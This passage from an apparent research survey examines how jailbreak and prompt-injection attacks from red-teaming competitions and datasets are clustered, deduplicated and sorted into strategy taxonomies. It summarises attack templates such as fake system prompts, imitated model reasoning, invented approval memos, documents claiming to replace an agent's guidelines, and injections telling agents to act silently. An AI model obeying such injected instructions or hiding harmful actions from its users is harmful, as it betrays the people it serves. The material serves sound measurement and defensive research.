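There is evidence for both kinds of algorithm. *GPTrace* (2025) applied them to the crash problem from the previous section, using embeddings of crash data from programs with known bugs. DBSCAN and its relative HDBSCAN, which looks for groups at many distances at once, did noticeably better than k-means. But on 4,663 prompt-injection templates, Damianakis and Psounis found that k-means agreed much better with their labels for attack techniques. They had set *k* to 33, the number of techniques in those labels, which gave k-means an advantage. With three embedding methods, HDBSCAN found 2, 4 and 16 clusters, and in the last two cases it labelled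 70% and 81% of the templates as noise. When they instead ran k-means on a two-dimensional map and chose *k* by silhouette, they got 10 clusters, so neither algorithm recovered the number of labelled techniques on its own.

### Embeddings mostly register the request

A jailbreak prompt usually contains a strategy and a harmful request, and the request has the larger effect on the embedding. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CoFiBreak*. They paired 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with five strategies from a taxonomy called Déjà Vu and nine from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote prompts that combined each strategy with each request. Song and colleagues then embedded the prompts with two models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and averaged the cosine similarity over different kinds of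 prompt pairs.

| Strategies | Embedding model | Same request, same strategy | Same request, different strategy | Different request, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | OpenAI | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | OpenAI | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing the strategy lowers the average similarity by 0.068, while changing the request lowers it by 0.370, more than five times as much. This ratio is smallest in the last row, at 2.3.

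A threshold of 0.5 would tend to group a fictional prompt about malware with an enciphered prompt about malware, and separate it from a fictional prompt about fraud. The number of clusters would then mostly reflect the number of requests in the test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* avoids this mistake by using its clusters only to label the attacker's objective and target. It identifies techniques separately, using a language model to score each prompt against a list and people to review the labels.

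One model wrote all the prompts in the experiment, and the results don't include pairs that differ in both request and strategy, so they don't show how much a shared strategy adds to similarity when the requests differ. Prompts that combine a long template with a short request may also give different results. But the pattern holds for both embedding models and both sets of strategies, and it is large enough that researchers should check raw clusters before interpreting them as strategies.

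### Erasing the request

An invented example with only two numbers per embedding shows what a remedy has to do. Let the first number reflect the request and the second the strategy:

- malware in fiction: (3, 1)
- malware in a cipher: (3, −1)
- fraud in fiction: (−3, 1)
- fraud in a cipher: (−3, −1)

The two malware prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the two pieces of fiction have a similarity of −0.8. If the software could delete the first number from each prompt's vector, prompts with the same strategy would score 1 and prompts with different strategies would score −1.

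Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for the request. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a method for finding and removing the relevant directions:

1. Label each embedding with the request it contains.
2. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. This is known as whitening.
3. Find the directions in which the average embeddings for different requests differ, and isolate the part of each embedding that lies along them.
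4. Undo the rescaling and subtract that part from the original embedding.

As a formula,

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of all the embeddings, *W* does the rescaling, *P* picks out the directions from step 3, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the invented example, the averages for malware and fraud are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the method removes the first number.

Afterwards, every request has the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is exactly the condition under which a linear classifier, which predicts from weighted sums of an embedding's numbers, can't predict the request better than a constant guess. Their proof covers a broad class of error measures. The method also changes the embeddings as little as possible on average.

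Song and colleagues used LEACE to train an attacking model to produce varied jailbreaks. They fitted LEACE on ten attacks for each of 104 requests, scaled the erased embeddings to length 1, and rewarded the model for attacks whose embeddings were far from those of its other attacks. They re-estimated the request directions every 20 steps with a simpler projection, because the model's attacks change during training.

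They also used erasure to compare ten attack methods, scoring diversity as half the average cosine distance between prompts. For this they used a third embedding model and fitted one eraser to the pooled prompts. On AdvBench, an attacker called ADV-LLM scored 0.305 before erasure and 0.004 after it, so nearly all of its apparent variety came from the requests. CoFiBreak itself rose from a tie for fifth place to first, but that ranking is weaker evidence because its developers had trained it to do well on a very similar measure.

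Erasure can also remove too little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that measures based on ranking can still distinguish two groups with equal averages. Suppose three malware prompts have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, while three fraud prompts are all at 0. Both averages are 0, but two of the three malware prompts rank below every fraud prompt. A clustering algorithm could still use that difference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear or finer-grained information about the request may remain after erasure.

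The opposite failure occurs when each request tends to appear with a particular strategy. Suppose the only prompts are a malware request framed as fiction, at (3, 1), and a fraud request written in a cipher, at (−3, −1). The averages for the two requests then differ in both numbers, so LEACE moves both prompts to (0, 0) and erases the strategy along with the request. Competition data may well have this problem, since particular strategies can suit particular challenges. Erasure works best when each request appears with many strategies, as it did in the similarity experiment.

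### Subtracting the bare request

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, describe another remedy as part of JailExpert, a system that reuses past jailbreaks. They embed the full prompt *J* and the bare request *I*, then subtract one from the other:

Δ = Φ(*J*) − Φ(*I*),

where Φ is the embedding model, in their case OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They call Δ the semantic drift. They group prompts by drift, use the silhouette score to check the groups, and compute a central vector for each. To attack a new request, JailExpert wraps it in each group's most typical template, computes the drift, and tries first the group whose centre is closest.

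The idea comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), which compared a model's internal activity on a jailbreak with its activity on the same request without the jailbreak. Most companies don't expose their models' internals, so Wang and colleagues instead used embeddings of the text, which anyone can compute.

In the invented example, suppose the bare malware request has the embedding (3, 0) and the bare fraud request (−3, 0). Subtraction ideally leaves (0, 1) for both pieces of fiction and (0, −1) for both ciphers, but only if the request contributes the same amount to the full prompt as it does alone. In a long template, the request might contribute only 1 or −1 instead of 3 or −3. Malware in fiction then has the drift (1, 1) − (3, 0) = (−2, 1) and fraud in fiction has (2, 1), so the request still affects the drift, with its sign reversed. The two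 fiction drifts have a cosine similarity of −0.6, while malware in fiction and malware in a cipher score 0.6.

Wang and colleagues' plot of drift vectors separates the four attack methods they collected, but those methods already look quite different as text. One, for example, hides requests in code with a decryption function. The paper's tests of JailExpert's components don't compare drift with ordinary embeddings, so they don't show how much the subtraction helped. Drift needs no fitting and works on a single prompt, but somebody has to supply the bare request.

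In a simpler approach, Damianakis and Psounis replaced the request with a placeholder and instructed the embedding model to "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." They used adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the k-means clusters matched their technique labels. The average over five runs was 0.51 with the instruction and 0.34 without it. Sorting the templates by source dataset, which ignores their text, scored 0.40, so the clusters beat that method only with the instruction.

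After the request was removed, each template still had the style typical of its dataset. When two templates used exactly the same techniques but came from different datasets, they shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. An evaluator who pools prompts from two competitions could therefore easily count one strategy twice.

### Checking the clusters

A threshold sweep repeats the grouping at many thresholds and reports the number of clusters at each. For the three prompts, connected components give one cluster up to 0.84, two between 0.84 and 0.85, and three above that. A count that holds over a wide range deserves more trust than one that holds only between 0.84 and 0.85. Reading the pairs that merge as the threshold falls also helps, since they may differ in kind from those that merge at higher thresholds. *Zyda* reports that most duplicates at a Jaccard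 threshold of 80% looked very similar, while duplicates across formats began to appear at 40%.

Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on a few prompts. The evaluator removes a random part of the data, groups the rest again, and checks whether the same pairs stay together. For example, at a threshold of 0.8, removing B from the three prompts raises the count from one cluster to two, because only B connected A and C. Rerunning k-means from different starting points is a weaker test because it doesn't change the data.

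It is also worth leaving out whole sources to see how much a result depends on each one. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of Damianakis and Psounis's 4,663 templates, and those 2,000 were built from just five frames and 400 tool names. Without that benchmark, the score with the instruction fell from 0.51 to 0.37, while the score without the instruction fell only from 0.34 to 0.33. Most of the instruction's advantage therefore depended on one highly repetitive dataset.

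Clusters can pass all these tests and still group prompts by what they request rather than by attack strategy, so people have to read some of the prompts. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks from one earlier method looked fairly uniform to human readers, even though their diversity scores seemed high.

Chen and colleagues had a research assistant compare 160 pairs of attacks from Tensor Trust without knowing the study's questions or how the pairs had been chosen. All 130 pairs from within families read as edited copies, and 98% used the same technique, so false merges were rare. The other 30 pairs came from different families that a looser threshold of 0.5 would have merged. These also all read as edited copies, but only 73% used the same technique. The strict threshold had therefore split some copies, but the looser one would have merged some different techniques. Only one person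 judged the pairs, and the sample had no pairs with similarity below 0.5, where any complete rewrites of the same idea would be.

A sample for checking strategies should include such distant pairs. It should also include pairs with the same request but different strategies, and pairs with the same strategy but different requests. If the software groups the same-request pairs and separates the same-strategy pairs, it is counting requests instead of strategies.

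## What happens to competition totals when similar attacks are merged?

The organisers of several public competitions have merged similar attacks. In one competition, counting each text once cut 461,640 submissions to 208,095. In another, researchers and language models sorted 271,588 attempts into 27 strategies. The results differ so much mainly because the first competition merged only identical texts, while the second grouped different texts that used the same strategy.

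### Identical emails

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built around a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails to an imaginary user, who only asked the assistant to summarise the inbox or answer a question about it. An attack succeeded if the email got past a defence, such as a classifier trained to spot prompt injections, and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Participants could see which steps of the attack had worked, but not the assistant's reply. Every attempt was scored automatically, so each one counted as a submission.

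The main phase combined four inbox arrangements, five defences and two models into 40 sub-levels. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions, of which 3,018 succeeded. A second phase, with 24 sub-levels and updated defences, added 90,916 submissions and 306 successes.

The organisers describe the result as a dataset of 208,095 "unique" attack submissions, counting each combination of subject and body once even if participants sent it to many sub-levels. Participants could also resend an email to the same sub-level without penalty, because one of the two models, Phi-3, could respond differently each time. On average, each text appears 2.2 times in the raw data.

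This kind of matching leaves reworded copies in the total. One team found an email structure that worked and had a language model write more emails with the same structure in different words. The team reported that one in every 10 to 15 succeeded. At that rate, 150 such emails would add 150 unique submissions and perhaps 10 to 15 successes to the dataset, all from one template.

Some of the 208,095 unique texts aren't attacks, because participants also sent emails just to see how the defences reacted. The organisers labelled a text as an injection if it had triggered the email tool, and used a language model to label the rest. They labelled 149,467 texts as injections, 37,707 as unclear and 11,952 as not injections, which adds up to about 9,000 fewer than the number of unique texts. The "unclear" emails mostly addressed a human reader but might still have been meant to sway the assistant.

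For the second phase, the organisers tried to keep near-duplicates out. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each successful attack from the first phase, then measured how far the paraphrases' embeddings were from the original's. Instead of using one threshold for every text, they set each attack's threshold at the distance to its farthest paraphrase, and the system was meant to block any new email closer to the attack than that. But as Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge, the method's guarantee covers only the kind of rewording that their paraphrasing model produces. The blocklist also contained only first-phase attacks, so participants could still make many versions of a new one.

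### From 271,588 attempts to 27 strategies

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, and its organisers tried to name the attack strategies in the data. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a calendar or a home-automation system, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a screen. Participants could read the conversation so far and fill in one marked gap in an email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

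The organisers removed exact copies of a text only when they targeted the same model in the same scenario. A participant who beat ten models with one text would still have ten successes, whereas under LLMail-Inject's rule it would count as one text.

Dziemian and colleagues then looked for strategies in five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, tagged each submission with up to eight strategies and described each one. This produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
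2. An embedding model turned the descriptions into embeddings, and k-means sorted them into nearly 1,000 clusters.
3. Gemini 3 Flash read ten random descriptions from each cluster and wrote a name and a summary.
4. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, condensed the nearly 1,000 summaries into a short list.
5. The researchers inspected the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

Nearly 1,000 clusters became 27 strategies in the last two steps, when a model and then the researchers decided how broad a strategy should be. The same data could have supported a list of 15 or 60. The published number is also slightly uncertain, because the appendix mentions 25 final strategies but lists 27.

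When the researchers assigned the 27 strategies back to the attempts, each attempt received about four, so the strategies overlap. The most common one, arguing that the harmful action has a valid reason, applies to 138,511 attempts, or about half. The paper calls these "submissions", but there were only 67,634 submissions, so they must be attempts. Telling the agent to act silently applies to 119,485 attempts, many of which presumably also argue for a valid reason.

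The overlap makes the success rates of individual strategies hard to interpret. Faking the model's own reasoning has the highest rate, at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation the lowest, at 1.6%. But 24 of the 27 strategies have rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. A successful attempt counts towards every strategy it used, so a useless strategy can have a respectable rate if people usually combine it with a good one.

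The 27 strategies don't give a count of distinct attacks, because two attempts can share three of their four strategy labels and the pipeline has no rule for deciding whether they are the same attack. Counting every different set of four labels as a separate attack would allow up to 17,550 attacks.

### Templates that work in many scenarios

In the search that found the 63 simulation attacks, Dziemian and colleagues embedded the successful attacks themselves instead of descriptions of them. They linked every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, found the connected components, and kept those that covered at least three scenarios, which left five clusters.

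| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| A formal document that claims to replace the agent's guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| High-priority rules set off with lines and emojis | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented "alignment" modes that change how rules apply | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless content, such as a job application, followed by malicious commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

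The five clusters contain 117 attacks. Keeping one attack from each would remove only 112 of the 8,648 successes, or 1.3%. The remaining successes may still include similar attacks, because the search discards any template that worked in only one or two scenarios, even if participants used it hundreds of times.

The simulation template also shows that a template is much narrower than a strategy. One of the 27 strategies is to present the task as a simulation, game or piece of fiction. It covers 9,263 attempts, of which 3.7%, or about 340, succeeded, while the largest cluster has only 63 successes.

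An earlier contest on the same platform used a similar search with a stricter threshold. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models over about a month. They made roughly 1.8 million attempts in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. Participants could type attacks directly or hide them in data that the agent would read. Part of the $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, so participants could earn more by repeating an attack that worked.

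To find reusable templates, Zou and colleagues embedded all successful single-message attacks and retrieved the 100 nearest neighbours of each. They linked two attacks only if they targeted different behaviours and had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and again took the connected components as clusters.

Requiring different targets is useful for finding templates that carry over to new tasks, but it makes the method unsuitable for removing duplicates. If participants used 500 copies of a template on one scenario and nowhere else, the copies would not form a cluster.

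The limit of 100 neighbours can also cause the search to miss a template that works in more than one scenario. Suppose participants aimed 300 near-copies of a template at one scenario and 300 at another, and the template worked in both. The 100 nearest neighbours of each copy might all target the same scenario as that copy, in which case the search would find no links between the two scenarios.

### Clusters within one scenario

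Zou and colleagues also looked at how attacks varied within a single target behaviour, in which the agent buys an item. They embedded the records of whole successful attacks and grouped them with DBSCAN. The attackers all wanted the same thing, so differences between requests could not determine the clusters. They found that the clusters "roughly correspond to broader attack strategies".

In three of the most common strategies across the contest, attackers replaced the agent's instructions with a fake system prompt, imitated the model's private reasoning, or pretended that a new session had begun.

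Clustering attacks within one scenario deals with the problem that embeddings mostly reflect the request, but the cluster counts can't be added across scenarios. If the same three strategies worked in all 44 scenarios, the sum would be 132, and someone would have to match clusters across scenarios to get back to three. Zou and colleagues publish clusters and examples, but no total number of strategies.

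The organisers of both contests also made smaller collections of attacks for testing other models. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter judge and then sampled up to five successes for each pair of model and scenario, which left 4,700 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine per pair and kept 2,679. These caps prevent a few easy targets from filling the collection, but they don't remove similar attacks, so all five attacks sampled for a pair could use the same template.

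### Winning attacks by competing programs

The cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, ran the AgentBeats Security Arena in March and April 2026. Teams built attacking and defending programs, all using the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes the rules. An attacking program had up to 15 rounds to make a defending program commit to an unsafe output, such as accepting a paper whose scores were too low. The attacker could read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender saw each round as a new conversation. The final scoring used 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

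The number of wins depended heavily on the definition of success, even before anyone merged similar attacks:

| Definition of a win | Wins |
|---|---|
| As recorded in the competition | 4,277 |
| Leaving out battles in which the defending program failed | 3,439 |
| Also applying strict checks to the defender's output | 2,526 |
| Also leaving out doubtful cases, such as approvals of apparently repaired code | 2,328 |

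The competition had recorded a win for the attacker in all 838 battles where the defending program crashed, timed out or returned an error. Together, the three corrections removed 46% of the wins. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, an invited talk at an ICLR 2026 workshop, Jain warned that crude judging methods often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks.

Merging similar attacks doesn't correct such mistakes and may make them more prominent. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, one behaviour required the agent to write in French, which its instructions forbade. A participant was credited with a success for making the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times. One false success hardly changes a total of 62,000. But because the trick is unlike most other attacks, a clustering method might well give it a group of its own, and it would then count as much as a strategy with thousands of successes.

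In its blog post *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, Lambda divides 1,433 "clean" winning attacks into 10 clusters, but doesn't explain how it selected those attacks or which clustering method it used. Four clusters contain 664 of the attacks (46%). Attacks from each of these clusters won in several scenarios, and together they cover 14 of the 21 scenarios. In one of the four, called "fake pre-approval", the attacker invents a memo or approval code and asks for automatic processing. This worked against both an agent that approves expenses and one that reorders industrial supplies.

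The other six clusters are each concentrated in a single scenario. They might contain strategies that only work there, or the software might have grouped the attacks by the scenario's vocabulary. In the second case, the six clusters might repeat strategies from the other four, so the number of strategies could be well below ten. It could also be above ten if some clusters mix several strategies. To find out, someone would have to read attacks from the six clusters and check whether any use fake pre-approval or another of the shared ideas.

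Lambda also found that winning attacks on an email-sorting agent fell into three clusters. It concludes that a thousand more attempts in one style would leave the other two untested. This is a good reason for testers to vary their strategies, whatever the exact number of clusters.

The schedule encouraged repetition. Only 22 attacking programs took part, and each met 20 or 21 defenders twice in every scenario, so it could use the same idea in up to 42 battles per scenario.

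### Near-copies with different results

About 9% of Lambda's winning attacks, or roughly 130, were nearly identical to an attack that failed, with a similarity of at least 0.95. In one pair, the successful attack asked about "the main differences" and the failed one about "the difference". Lambda takes such pairs as evidence that one word can decide whether a defence works.

Chance could explain some of the differences in results between paired versions. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack sometimes failed when they ran it again on the same model. To show that the wording caused a difference, Lambda would need to run both versions of each pair many times.

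Merging near-duplicates can distort the success rate when near-identical attempts have different outcomes. Suppose one of ten near-identical attempts succeeds. Their success rate is 10% if they are counted separately, but 100% if they are merged into one attack that counts as successful. Merging only the successes avoids this, but dividing the resulting number of distinct attacks by the original number of attempts doesn't give a meaningful success rate.

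In another experiment, merging had no effect. Jain and colleagues had three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attack and defend in 945 battles. They counted two winning texts as the same attack if the texts were identical or had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. All 78 genuine wins remained separate.

The similarity test found that no two texts were close copies, and no attack beat all three defenders. The researchers consider both results consistent with 78 wins that reflect different mechanisms. The similarity test is weak support for that, because a model that writes a new attack for every battle will rarely produce close copies, even if it always uses the same idea. In the competition itself, four clusters covered almost half of the wins that Lambda examined.

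Jain and colleagues also report that the three attackers together found 1.4 to 2.2 times as many unique attacks as the best one alone. An appendix, which uses a different success check, gives the counts for one such ratio. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attackers had 15, 3 and 7 distinct successes, for a total of 25, or 1.67 times the best attacker's total. No two successes merged, so the 25 is the sum of the wins, and it took three times as many battles as the best attacker fought alone. This comparison can't show whether a second attacking model adds new ideas or just more attempts.

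### One person, one strategy, many attempts

Neither exact matching nor a similarity threshold catches the repetition when a participant writes hundreds of different texts around one idea. Dziemian and colleagues left such repeats in the Arena's data and note that the repeats could bias the ranking of strategies by success rate.

There is no obvious correction. For example, one participant might try a strategy 1,000 times and succeed 10 times, while 20 others try it once each and five succeed.

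| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pool all attempts | 15 of 1,020, or 1.5% |
| Average the participants' own rates | 24% |
| Count participants who succeeded at least once | 6 of 21, or 29% |

Pooling all attempts measures how often the average attempt succeeds, but one person who makes many attempts can determine the result. Averaging each participant's success rate gives everyone the same weight, even though a rate based on one attempt is very uncertain. Counting the participants who succeeded at least once treats somebody who needed a hundred attempts the same as somebody who succeeded immediately. Each is a reasonable measure of something different, so the organisers would have to decide what they want to know before removing anything.

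To count strategies, the organisers could record each strategy once per participant and report how many people succeeded with it. This would distinguish a strategy that nine people used from one that a single person used 63 times. It wouldn't establish that the nine people found the strategy independently. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques. This method would also require reliable labels, and with four overlapping strategies per attempt, one text would add to four counts.

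Organisers can also use the rules to reduce repetition. In LLMail-Inject, a team scored only for its first success on each sub-level and got more points for sub-levels that few others had solved. A team could still use one template on all 40 sub-levels, so a blocklist like the one in the second phase could be a useful addition. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which worked on the Arena's analysis methods, says in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to advise on the design of future competitions.

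### Comparing the reductions

| Data | Before | After | Ratio | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, all submissions | 461,640 | 208,095 | 2.2 | an exact text |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, all attempts | 271,588 | 27 | about 10,000 | a strategy, with about four per attempt |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks in the five template clusters | 117 | 5 | 23 | a template that worked in at least three scenarios |
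| Agent Red Teaming, successes | about 62,000 | no total | none | no overall grouping |
| AgentBeats, Lambda's selected wins | 1,433 | 10 | 143 | a cluster of similar attacks |
| Three commercial models, genuine wins | 78 | 78 | 1 | texts with a similarity of at least 0.95 |

The Arena's ratio starts from all attempts, including failures, while Lambda started from selected wins, so the ratios don't show that the Arena's participants were 70 times as repetitive as the AgentBeats programs. Dividing only the Arena's 8,648 successes by 27 gives 320 instead of 10,000. Using the nearly 1,000 clusters left after the pipeline's second step would lower that to about 9.

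LLMail-Inject and the Arena also differ in how many duplicates had already been removed from their totals. LLMail-Inject's 461,640 submissions still include exact copies, whereas the Arena's organisers had removed many of theirs before counting 271,588 attempts. LLMail-Inject also ignores the sub-level when it matches texts, so part of its reduction comes from people trying the same email against several defences, a sensible tactic that doesn't imply they had run out of ideas.

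The ratios also grow with the size of a contest. If Arena participants had made twice as many attempts with the same 27 strategies, the ratio would have doubled. A contest may have a high ratio because its participants were unimaginative, because it lasted longer, or because it paid people for every success.

A fair comparison of the contests would need the same pipeline, the same unit and equal numbers of attempts. Researchers could already try this with two of them, because the organisers of LLMail-Inject have published all submissions and Jain and colleagues have released the 18,422 battles from AgentBeats' final scoring. Dziemian and colleagues have published 95 of the successful Arena attacks and shared the full data only with the UK and US government institutes.

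## Who decides what the strategies are, and how fine should the categories be?

The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena settled on 27 strategies, but other teams have sorted attacks into between four and 5,688 groups. To interpret such a number, readers need to know who drew up the categories, what they started from, and whether someone else would sort the same attacks the same way.

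### Building categories from attack records

The most direct method starts from the attacks themselves:

1. Researchers read a sample and write a short description, or code, of how each attack works. They have no list to choose from yet, so this step has the name open coding.
2. They merge codes that mean the same thing. "Asks for a film scene" and "claims to be writing a novel" might both become "fiction".
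3. They define each category and write placement rules for attacks that could fit more than one.
4. At least two people label a new sample independently, and the team measures how often they agree.
5. The team discusses the disagreements, revises the rules and repeats step 4 with attacks that nobody has labelled. They then relabel the earlier attacks under the latest rules.

The rules for assigning attacks to categories can be quite detailed. In their classification of prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis count a claim of authority as social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose, but as structural spoofing if it appears inside a fake system tag. They also count an attacker pretending to be someone else as social engineering, but telling the model to be someone else as scenario framing. Other researchers could reasonably choose different rules, but written rules at least help two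 annotators classify the same attack the same way.

Annotators sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of attacks on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

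Suppose two annotators each judge whether 100 attacks use fiction. They disagree on 20, and each annotator says "fiction" for 10 of those.

| Sample | Both say fiction | Both say not fiction | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 80% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Second | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | 0.38 |

The annotators agree equally often in both samples, but in the second they both choose the label "fiction" so often that much of their agreement could be chance. If an attack can have several labels, researchers can calculate kappa for each label separately.

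### Categories from earlier papers and from competitions

Few jailbreak taxonomies come from open coding alone. Many researchers start with published lists of techniques, which saves time and makes it easier to compare results with earlier work. But these lists use different criteria to group attacks. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) divides 17 published methods into six categories, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) groups attacks by the training failure they exploit, with a "mixed" group for those that exploit more than one. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) describes many classifications as ad hoc and groups attacks by level of language, from spelling to how people use language in context.

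HackAPrompt, a competition held in 2023, combined published lists with new data. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that more than 2,800 people tried to make three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The competition left two datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, where participants could try things out | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
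| Submissions to the leaderboard | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

Most of the difference presumably comes from selection, since people could test a prompt before submitting it. The choice of dataset therefore affects which techniques look common or effective before anyone chooses the categories.

To build their taxonomy, Schulhoff and colleagues listed the techniques in earlier papers, removed duplicates, and added new ones from the competition. They also renamed two techniques because other authors had used very similar names for different things. The result was 29 techniques, some of which are types or parts of others. The techniques therefore overlap heavily. Almost every prompt injection in the data counts as a "compound instruction", because the term covers any prompt with two or more instructions.

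*Guarding the Guardrails* also based its initial taxonomy on earlier papers. The researchers ran a challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The nine tasks included eliciting biased answers and extracting a hidden word. The researchers adjusted the taxonomy to fit what they saw, then labelled 1,364 conversations by hand, often with several labels each. Of these conversations, 185 were successful attacks.

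| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with training data, but here it means manipulating the conversation. The attacker might escalate gradually, supply examples in which a model complies, or plant false premises.

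Families that people used more often didn't necessarily work better. Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, but data poisoning had the highest success rate. Conflicting goals ranked second by use and fifth by success. The exact success ranking isn't reliable, because data poisoning had 198 conversations and chance could easily produce its two-point lead. The tasks also varied in difficulty. One had a success rate of 48%, so any family that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

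Which family comes out on top also depends on who sorts the strategies. Data poisoning came first in the Sapienza researchers' table, but that family would not exist under Damianakis and Psounis's rules, which class gradual escalation and false premises as social engineering and invented examples of compliance as structural spoofing.

### One mechanism per attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, wanted categories that it could use to choose test attacks and that outside auditors could check. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the MLCommons working group built them. The group searched academic databases and online lists of attacks, drafted a tree of categories from existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge, and then tried to place real attacks in it.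 Each branch must divide by one stated rule, and each attack must fit exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or leaves.

The group kept revising until a full pass through the attacks met these conditions:

- No attack needed a new category.
- No category needed splitting or merging.
- No two categories described the same mechanism.
- Every category had at least one real example.

They also required the tree to stay small enough for practitioners to use, which is a matter of judgement. The group can add an attack from outside the literature search if it has suddenly become prominent and members agree that press coverage, uptake by practitioners or interest from standards bodies justifies including it.

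The tree has four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in an encoding or a structured format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together.

These divide into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Maple and colleagues use the same tree in version 1.0 of the benchmark, published in October 2026. They implemented 12 attacks, at least one from each category, so the attacks cover at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms.

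The 17 mechanisms are not meant to cover every way of attacking a model. The working group left out attacks that need several messages, as well as instructions hidden in outside documents. The tree therefore doesn't include gradual escalation over several turns, which is one of the techniques in Sapienza's data poisoning family.

### Letting a language model find the tactics

In 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale* took a different approach. The researchers collected 16,854 jailbreak prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations, read about 200 of them, and wrote down 35 tactics, a process close to open coding. They then used GPT-4 to identify known and potentially new tactics in all the prompts and to define each new one. It reported 105,438 uses of tactics, or about six per prompt. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 5,688 clusters.

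Some of these are probably tactics nobody had described before. The researchers' examples include putting a content warning before the harmful material and disguising harm as humour. But the number of clusters also depends on how finely GPT-4 distinguished tactics. The researchers applied the same procedure to 398 prompts based on PAP's 40 persuasion techniques and got 118 clusters. The prompts may also use tactics other than persuasion, but about three clusters per technique suggests that the procedure often splits one idea into several.

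The two sets of conversations yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, which adds up to 741 more than the combined total of 5,688. If the clusters mean the same thing in both sets, only those 741, or 13% of the total, appear in both. Ordinary chatbot users presumably share the popular tricks, so most of the other clusters must be either rare tactics or slightly different descriptions of common ones, though the totals alone don't show which.

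### Same attacks, different totals

| Source | What the researchers worked from | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar* | 17 published methods | 6 |
| Maple and colleagues | papers and online lists of attacks | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 mechanisms |
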